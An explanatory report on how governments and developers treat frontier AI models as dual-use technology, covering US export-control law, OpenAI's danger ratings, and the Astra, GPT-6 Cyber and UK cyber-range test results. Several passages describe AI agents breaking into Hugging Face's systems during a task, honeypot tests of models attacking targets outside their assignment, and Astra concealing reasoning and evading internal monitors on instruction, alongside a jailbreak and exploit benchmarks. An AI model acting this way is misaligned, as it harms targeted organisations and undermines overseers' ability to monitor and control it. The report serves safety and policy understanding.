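# How Developers and Governments Describe Frontier AI Models as Dual-Use Technology and Weapons

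## What "dual use" means and how export control works

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

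Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies that build such models often describe them as dangerous, and governments increasingly call them dual-use technology or weapons. Both terms are older than AI and have legal meanings in export control. Export control laws restrict what people may send abroad, including machines, documents and know-how, and often require the sender to get a licence first.

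### Dual use

Congress defined "dual-use" in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the main US statute on dual-use exports. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), an item is dual-use if it has both civilian applications and applications in the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. The definition does not depend on the maker's intentions or on how much harm the item could do.

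Computer security offers a clear example of dual use. Suppose a program copies whatever a user types into a fixed space in memory without checking the length. Defenders and attackers can both find this flaw by reading the code closely. A defender then adds the missing check, while an attacker writes an input so long that it spills into the neighbouring memory and makes the machine run the attacker's instructions. Specialists call a working method of attack an exploit, and a flaw unknown to the software's maker a zero-day. The work of defenders and attackers differs only at the last step, and even there it overlaps, because defenders also write exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious. An AI model that is good at finding flaws is therefore useful to both defenders and attackers.

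The dispute over Fable 5 was about this overlap. Someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, work that defenders do every day. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

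In biology, making a vaccine and making a weapon often require the same laboratory techniques for growing a pathogen, keeping it alive and concentrating it. Some of the materials involved are on the US list of controlled dual-use goods, which puts microorganisms and toxins in the same category as chemicals, as the University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* shows. The worry about AI models is mostly about knowledge, because a model might guide an untrained person through steps that used to take years of laboratory work to learn.

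### Misusable products, dual-use technology and weapons

People can misuse almost any product. When someone uses an ordinary word processor to write fraudulent letters, the authorities prosecute the fraudster. The software stays on sale, and its maker can normally export it without government permission.

Dual-use technology gets closer attention than ordinary goods, but the statutory definition alone does not distinguish the two well, since a lorry also has civilian and military applications. In practice, the difference arises when the Commerce Department adds a type of item to its control list or imposes conditions on particular buyers and uses. The seller can still treat the item as an ordinary commercial product, but needs permission to send it to some countries or customers.

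For export purposes, a weapon is a "defense article" on the US Munitions List. The State Department keeps that list in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), under the Arms Export Control Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation*. Defense Department specialists review the licence applications that the State Department refers to them, and Congress reviews notifications of proposed arms sales (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

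The division between the two systems does not exactly match the division between civilian and military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The bureau's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* explains that the EAR cover purely civilian items, dual-use items, and some items with only military uses that do not warrant control under ITAR. Calling something a weapon also does not move it from one system to the other. Sacks spoke of a cyber weapon, but Commerce issued its order to Anthropic under the dual-use rules.

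### From an item to a licence

An exporter first works out whether an item is "subject to the EAR", and it usually is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, includes everything located in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. It also includes foreign-made goods with enough controlled American content (more than 25 per cent of their value for most destinations, 10 per cent for a few) and some goods made abroad with specified American technology. It excludes items that another agency alone controls, such as arms under ITAR.

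Most published information and software is exempt from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats technology or software as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for example by downloading it from an open website. Research results meant for publication are also exempt, but a company that decides to keep them proprietary loses the exemption. A model that a developer withholds because it thinks the model is dangerous can therefore remain subject to the EAR, although posting it for anyone to download may exempt it.

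An item that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence. To find out whether it does, the exporter checks the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, numbered from 0 for nuclear items to 9 for propulsion systems and space vehicles. Each entry has an export control classification number, or ECCN. For example, in January 2025 BIS created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of certain AI models, the numbers that make up a trained model. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to equipment or software. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS never enforced the rule that contained this entry, and that it removed the entry on 19 November 2026. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99.

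Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. For example, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, sending controlled information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while the law may forbid sending it to a Russian in Russia altogether. Siwen Cremean notes in *AI Export Controls* (2025) that controls on particular end users and end uses also apply to unlisted goods of US origin, which are classified as EAR99. Exporters apply to BIS for licences, and ECRA allows the Commerce Department to attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

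### Deemed exports and "is informed" letters

Two features of this system matter a good deal for AI companies.

An export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule applies to anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A deemed export requires a "release", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as an inspection, or a spoken or written exchange, that reveals technology or source code to the foreign person. Sharing object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, does not count as a deemed export.

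Frontier AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so this rule affects them even inside their own offices. Staff may also use early models that lack the safeguards of the public versions. Just Security's article recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence contractors already use. Under these plans, companies would log how employees use internal models, screen staff and limit who can reach sensitive systems.

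An "is informed" letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose a licence requirement on a single company without changing the public rules. *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) distinguishes these letters from the several kinds of warning BIS sends. One such warning, the "red flag" letter, alerts a company that one of its customers may have passed goods on illegally, and leaves the company to investigate before it ships again. An "is informed" letter creates a legal duty and specifies which items or activities now need a licence, how BIS will judge applications, and how to apply. A company that goes ahead without the licence faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach of the EAR.

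Letters appeal to the government because they take effect at once, whereas a public rule normally involves notice and a period for comment. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The letters are also confidential, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and they bind only the company that receives them. A competitor with an equally capable model has no new duty and may be unable to learn what level of ability worried the officials.

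A more open alternative is the 0Y521 series, a category on the control list that BIS uses for temporary controls on items it has yet to classify properly. The law firm Mayer Brown suggested in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that BIS could publish an entry there with technical parameters for AI models, so that every developer would know at what point a model concerns the government.

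### Weights, outputs and hosted access

Export control requires an item to control, but with an AI model it is not obvious what that item is. A government might try to control the weights, the outputs, or access to the running model.

Model weights are the closest thing to a conventional export. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, remove its safeguards, or study it to build a rival. A thief who takes the file abroad has the whole capability, and the developer cannot revoke it. But most people who use a commercial frontier model never handle its weights. They have hosted access, meaning they send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's servers, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software call another. A control on weights alone would not affect these users. Rozenshtein argues that it would instead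 restrict the developer's own foreign employees, possibly including the researchers best placed to fix whatever had alarmed the government.

Outputs are the text and code that a model produces. Both the EAR and ITAR control information by its content, so a missile schematic is as sensitive when it comes from a chatbot as when it comes from an engineer. In work published by Just Security, the Law Reform Institute and a former analyst of ITAR cases tested whether models produce controlled information. The institute asked public models from four leading US developers plain questions, without jailbreaks, and every model produced information that ITAR would probably cover in at least one category of arms. Nobody built anything from the answers to check them, so the test is better evidence that models will give out controlled kinds of information than that the information works.

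The institute argues that the exemption for published information does not necessarily cover a model's output, even though models learn largely from public text. It says that a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that no one has published, and that a reply to one user is not a publication in any case. This seems right, but developers can hardly follow the resulting rule. Deciding whether a single document falls under export control can take an expert hours, and the answer depends partly on the recipient's nationality, which a chatbot cannot reliably check. A developer could have its model refuse everything in the controlled fields, but that would also block much legitimate work in aerospace, manufacturing and computing.

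Controlling hosted access shuts out the user altogether, so no one has to judge each answer. A foreign customer therefore loses help with spreadsheets as well as help in attacking networks. The control is also hard to limit to foreigners, because people can reach a model without logging in under their own names. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies after the June order to look for the model inside internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents, any of which might pass along a foreign employee's request. It is disputed whether hosted access is an export at all. Mayer Brown notes that BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

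BIS has dealt with remote use of advanced chips indirectly, by controlling exports of the chips themselves. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship these chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

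### Capability thresholds

AI companies also grade their own models. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a company sets in advance, such as being able to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. When the company's tests indicate that a model has reached that level, its policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as classifiers that block certain requests or tighter security around the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have their own scale, so a rating on one does not translate directly into a rating on another. These scales are separate from the Commerce Control List, so a model does not acquire an ECCN when it crosses a company's threshold, and its developer needs no new export licence unless the government decides to require one.

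## OpenAI's danger ratings from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI first warned the public about one of its models in February 2019, more than three years before it released ChatGPT. It has since replaced one-off warnings with a formal danger scale. In September 2026 it announced that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the top of that scale for cybersecurity, and released the model two days later.

### GPT-2

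On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. The company had trained it to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could often continue for several paragraphs in the same style. OpenAI published a paper, some samples and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

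*Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, gave malicious use as the reason for withholding the model. People might use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. OpenAI inferred these risks from the quality of the model's samples and had not caught anyone using it in these ways. It said it was unsure whether withholding the model was the right decision. It acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the work, but hoped a delay would give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

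The version OpenAI released in February had 124 million parameters (OpenAI first gave the figure as 117 million). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November 2019. Meanwhile, it gave the larger versions to a few universities to study.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their own ideology. People surveyed by Cornell University researchers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the score for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone.

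Many researchers saw the warning as publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing others from reproducing its results. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that GPT-2 was a modest advance on known methods and that the press coverage was out of proportion. OpenAI had added to the suspicion that it wanted publicity by showing the model to journalists before the announcement. In August 2019, about six months after the announcement, two recent Brown University graduates released their own model the same size as the full GPT-2, built with roughly $50,000 worth of computing.

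The lack of misuse suggests that OpenAI overestimated the model, which was of limited use to propagandists because it tended to repeat itself and drift off topic. It does not show that the critics were right about the company's motives.

OpenAI had few ways to control how people used GPT-2 in 2019, because releasing the model meant publishing its weights, which could not be taken back. In June 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 through an API and kept the weights on its own servers. This let it cut off a customer, block certain requests, or offer different customers different versions of the same model. OpenAI's later danger ratings depend on this control over access.

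### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's capability thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company wrote the framework well before its models came close to the dangerous levels.

The framework's first edition, from 2023, graded risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards, and OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework around two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and it now judges separately whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI can therefore sell a model to the public while still rating it Critical.

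In the 2025 edition, OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It stopped tracking persuasion, the category closest to its fears about GPT-2. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

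In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale. It might do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

- It can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. "Hardened" means that the owners have deliberately made the system difficult to attack.
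- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when a person gives it only a general goal.

Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, and the 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified them. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, with oversight from a board committee, and does not need approval from any outside body.

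OpenAI first applied the High rating in biology. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, and treated it as High as a precaution, without firm evidence that it had crossed the threshold. The first High model in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI had expected this. Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* reports that the company's scores on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent that November. In these exercises, a contestant breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve hidden text.

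### Astra and the first Critical rating

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's best public model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also rated High. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to secure the infrastructure.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development that was not involved in the break-in. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, strengthened protection of the weights, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky activity. On 1 September, it said that Astra met the Critical threshold.

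Part of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra far outperformed Sol on this test, and during it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account.

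These are serious results, but one browser and one operating system do not clearly amount to the "many" critical systems in OpenAI's first condition. The security lab Irregular also found limits when it set Astra to attack real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones and 39 per cent of hard ones. Sol had solved between 14 and 17 per cent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite. On the evidence public in September, OpenAI appears to have applied its threshold cautiously to a model that had only just reached it.

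### How a Critical model went on sale

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September and called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. A limited set of organisations got access that day. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans were to get access within days, as were customers of OpenAI's API and of the Microsoft and Amazon clouds.

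The framework allowed this because OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The company had to guard against both people misusing the model and the model attacking something on its own initiative.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers to detect abuse. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Stricter rules apply to accounts that look risky. OpenAI also accepted that the safeguards would interfere with legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that they might slow or stop tasks unrelated to security.

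OpenAI relied on training and monitoring to address the danger that Astra might act on its own. It built a "honeypot" test from the hardest tasks in the exercise that led to the Hugging Face break-in, with tempting targets placed around the assigned one. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. In public use, another set of classifiers checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

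OpenAI disclosed at launch that the monitoring has a weakness. Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responded that the model did this under instruction, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That response is reasonable, but it leaves safety more dependent on the training. A few days after the launch, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

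The whole decision depends on the word "sufficiently", which the framework does not define numerically. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran most of the tests, and stood to earn money from a favourable answer.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November 2026, seven years to the day after it released the full GPT-2, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training in finding flaws and writing exploits. It refuses fewer requests that both attackers and defenders make. OpenAI rated it Critical, like Astra. It had rated the previous cyber model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, High.

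OpenAI built an automated pipeline to find flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many of the world's servers. Some agents search the code for flaws, others check whether the flaws are real, and others try to write an exploit and then a patch. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws, meaning it could trigger them on demand, and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55 per cent. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 exploits with the same research software. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that 588 of the 948 exploited flaws were previously unknown.

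All 948 flaws let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. They would not give an outsider access. However, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that they all came from a single run that cost $1.2 million. That is about $1,300 per flaw, including the exploit and a proposed patch.

OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber to search Mozilla's Firefox browser for flaws. The model found 81 new flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and showed that 30 known ones were worse than people had thought. This is the best-supported of OpenAI's claims, because Mozilla judged the severity itself and has released fixes for many of the flaws. Earlier AI models had already searched Firefox, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) noted, so these flaws remained after a previous search.

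On ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1 per cent. The gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra is smaller. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3 per cent of flaws in web applications without seeing the source code, and Astra found 32 per cent. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular judged the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's set of challenges.

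OpenAI emphasized how well GPT-6 Cyber follows instructions as much as how skilled it is. In a honeypot version of ExploitGym, the model attacked something outside its assignment in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added its usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so in no runs.

Since the public model and the restricted one have the same rating and similar skill, the main difference for a customer is how much of that skill the safeguards let through. OpenAI sorts security professionals through a vetting programme called Daybreak, which has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for work that imitates an attacker. In November 2026 access stood as follows:

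| Customer | Model | Cyber work allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Paying ChatGPT users and API customers | GPT-6 Astra with full safeguards | Ordinary use; the safeguards block harmful requests and some legitimate security work |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra with wider defensive access, in early testing for selected organisations and individual researchers | Reviewing code, analysing malware, investigating incidents |
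| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber for the whole tier; GPT-6 Cyber for a select group, with the rest to follow within weeks | Simulating attacks, testing a client's defences by breaking in, building tools for such tests |

Companies that defend critical infrastructure have their own Red group. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from networks that OpenAI has approved, so a stolen password alone should not be enough to reach it.

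The old accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity has, if anything, a stronger commercial basis now. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth cyber model of the year, and the company had just hired a chief revenue officer from the security software business. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. Buyers in that market would take "too dangerous for the general public" as a recommendation. But when critics first made the accusation, in February 2019, most of them had access only to samples and a much smaller version of GPT-2, whereas in 2026 outside testers such as Irregular could examine the models that OpenAI rated Critical.

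### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, ran the most important outside test. On 1 December 2026 it published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had launched in November and also rated Critical.

UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range modelled on a small, weakly defended company. The new range, Zero Energy, was meant to be far harder. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a planted weak path for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy was meant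 to test whether a model could find its own way into a network with no planted weakness.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

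The conditions favoured the models. UK AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results therefore do not show what a member of the public could do with Astra. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, so a real company with an alert security team would be a harder target.

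Even so, the institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. They also fill a gap in OpenAI's own case, because the September evidence was mostly about finding and exploiting individual flaws. Zero Energy provides evidence on the second condition, a complete attack on a hardened target. The test also makes the safeguards look more important than they did in September, because if the unrestricted model can do this for $168, the refusals and classifiers are what stop a ChatGPT subscriber from doing the same.

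### The US government's part

Nothing in OpenAI's public account suggests that the US government limited Astra's release. On 7 August the company promised to work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model. In its statements of 1 and 3 September, OpenAI attributed the delay to its own work on safeguards and mentioned no order, licence requirement or official request to hold Astra back. GPT-5.6 had launched in stages earlier that summer. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies came on 29 September, after Astra's release.

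"Is informed" letters are confidential, so OpenAI may have received one without disclosing it. But it could hardly have made a general release to ChatGPT subscribers and cloud customers under an order like the one Anthropic received in June, which shut out every foreign national. OpenAI also sets the limits on GPT-6 Cyber, since it chooses the members of Daybreak and can change the tiers when it likes. The Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, but it issued no comparable public order after OpenAI gave its own model the company's highest danger rating.

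## The US rule that put model weights on the export control list

The US government's first attempt to define dangerous capability in law relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, whereas OpenAI rates models by testing what they can do. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations. President Biden used it in 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the government, and the Commerce Department used it in January 2025 to decide which model weights needed an export licence.

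### The 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in many contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gave three examples of these tasks:

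- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws
- evading human control through deception

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. The definition was much narrower than ECRA's definition of dual-use, which sets no minimum level of harm.

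Officials had no agreed test for these abilities, so the order used compute as a stand-in until Commerce set better criteria. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and safety test results for any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. They did not need permission to train or release these models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule proposed that September, would have made the reporting routine. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

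The order also told Commerce to consult the public and report on models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency within Commerce, described this task in its request for comments, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency published its report on 30 July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

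### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

In Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department went beyond reporting requirements and put some model weights under export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It also tightened controls on advanced chips. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register two days later, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

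BIS based its account of the danger on government assessments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had warned in February 2024 that AI could support powerful cyberattacks, serve foreign militaries, assist mass surveillance and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. The Department of Homeland Security had raised similar concerns about chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

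BIS chose to control weights because they are hard to replace and easy to copy. A model's design and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, but they are useless without trained weights. Producing those weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. BIS worried that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to all of the model's capabilities.

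BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS also wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI and give developers time to understand each generation's risks before its weights spread.

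The rule divided the world into three groups. The first was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The last was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The middle group was every other country, including Poland, Switzerland and India.

| Group | Weights under ECCN 4E091 | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 listed allies | No licence for companies based there if they met security conditions | Generally no licence for companies based there if they certified compliance |
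| Most other countries | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial for companies based there | Licences up to a national cap for 2025 to 2027, with higher limits for approved data centres |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | Existing strict controls stayed in place |

The national cap was 790 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. That is equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

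The Federal Register text is inconsistent about how strictly BIS would treat applications to export model weights. One passage of the introduction states that every application would face a presumption of denial. The binding text, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applies that presumption only to users that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, outside the listed countries.

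Companies that stored controlled weights abroad had to keep them on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those devices. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined API. Companies also had to vet people who could enter the data centre without an escort.

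US jurisdiction extended to weights that a foreign company trained abroad if it used chips subject to US controls. But the rule did not restrict two groups that the June 2026 order against Anthropic would shut out. Permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a listed ally needed no deemed export licence for the weights, whatever their nationality. BIS also put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or API. A business in India could have kept using a controlled American model, although the developer might not have been able to store a copy of the weights with an Indian company.

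### The exemption for open weights

The rule exempted published weights, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open-weight models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought open weights did more good than harm "for now", because small companies could build on them and independent researchers could study them for safety problems.

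The exemption also covered open models that a company had trained further in private, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. That limit was a fixed number of operations or 25 per cent of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The introduction to the rule gives the fixed number as 2 × 10²⁵, while the National Law Review gives it as 2.5 × 10²⁵.

Open models could also raise the threshold for closed ones. A closed model was exempt if its developer had trained it with less compute than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If a company published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, closed models trained with less than that would drop off the list. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal the weights of a weaker model when they could download a stronger one. This makes sense, but it meant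 that a company in any country could loosen the American control for everyone by publishing a strong enough model.

### Compute as a measure of danger

BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Researchers had found that performance depends heavily on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute used, and that more compute generally produces a better model if the architecture stays the same.

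A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply three numbers:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for any one token. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters.

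Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 60 per cent of the threshold, so the developer could increase the training data to about 83 trillion tokens before the model reached 10²⁶. Later training, such as fine-tuning, would also count towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data would not. If the total stayed below the threshold, ECCN 4E091 would not cover the weights, even if the model could break into hardened networks.

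This turned out to be a realistic example. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

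If the government had enforced the Diffusion Rule, the rule would have missed some of the models it was written to control. BIS's argument holds for a fixed architecture, but developers keep improving their methods. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 10²⁵ two years later. A fixed threshold would then exempt models with abilities it once controlled. If outsiders' estimates are unreliable, the government also needs the developer's own records to know whether a model exceeds the threshold.

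Compute thresholds are easier to defend as a way to choose which models need closer scrutiny. Developers set a compute budget before training, so a government can impose duties before a dangerous model exists, whereas capability tests can only be run on an existing model. Training compute is also easier to measure than danger, and deliberate underperformance on a test cannot hide how much compute was used. A high threshold exempts the great majority of developers from paperwork. Compute also remains scarce and valuable, and Kaplan still called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

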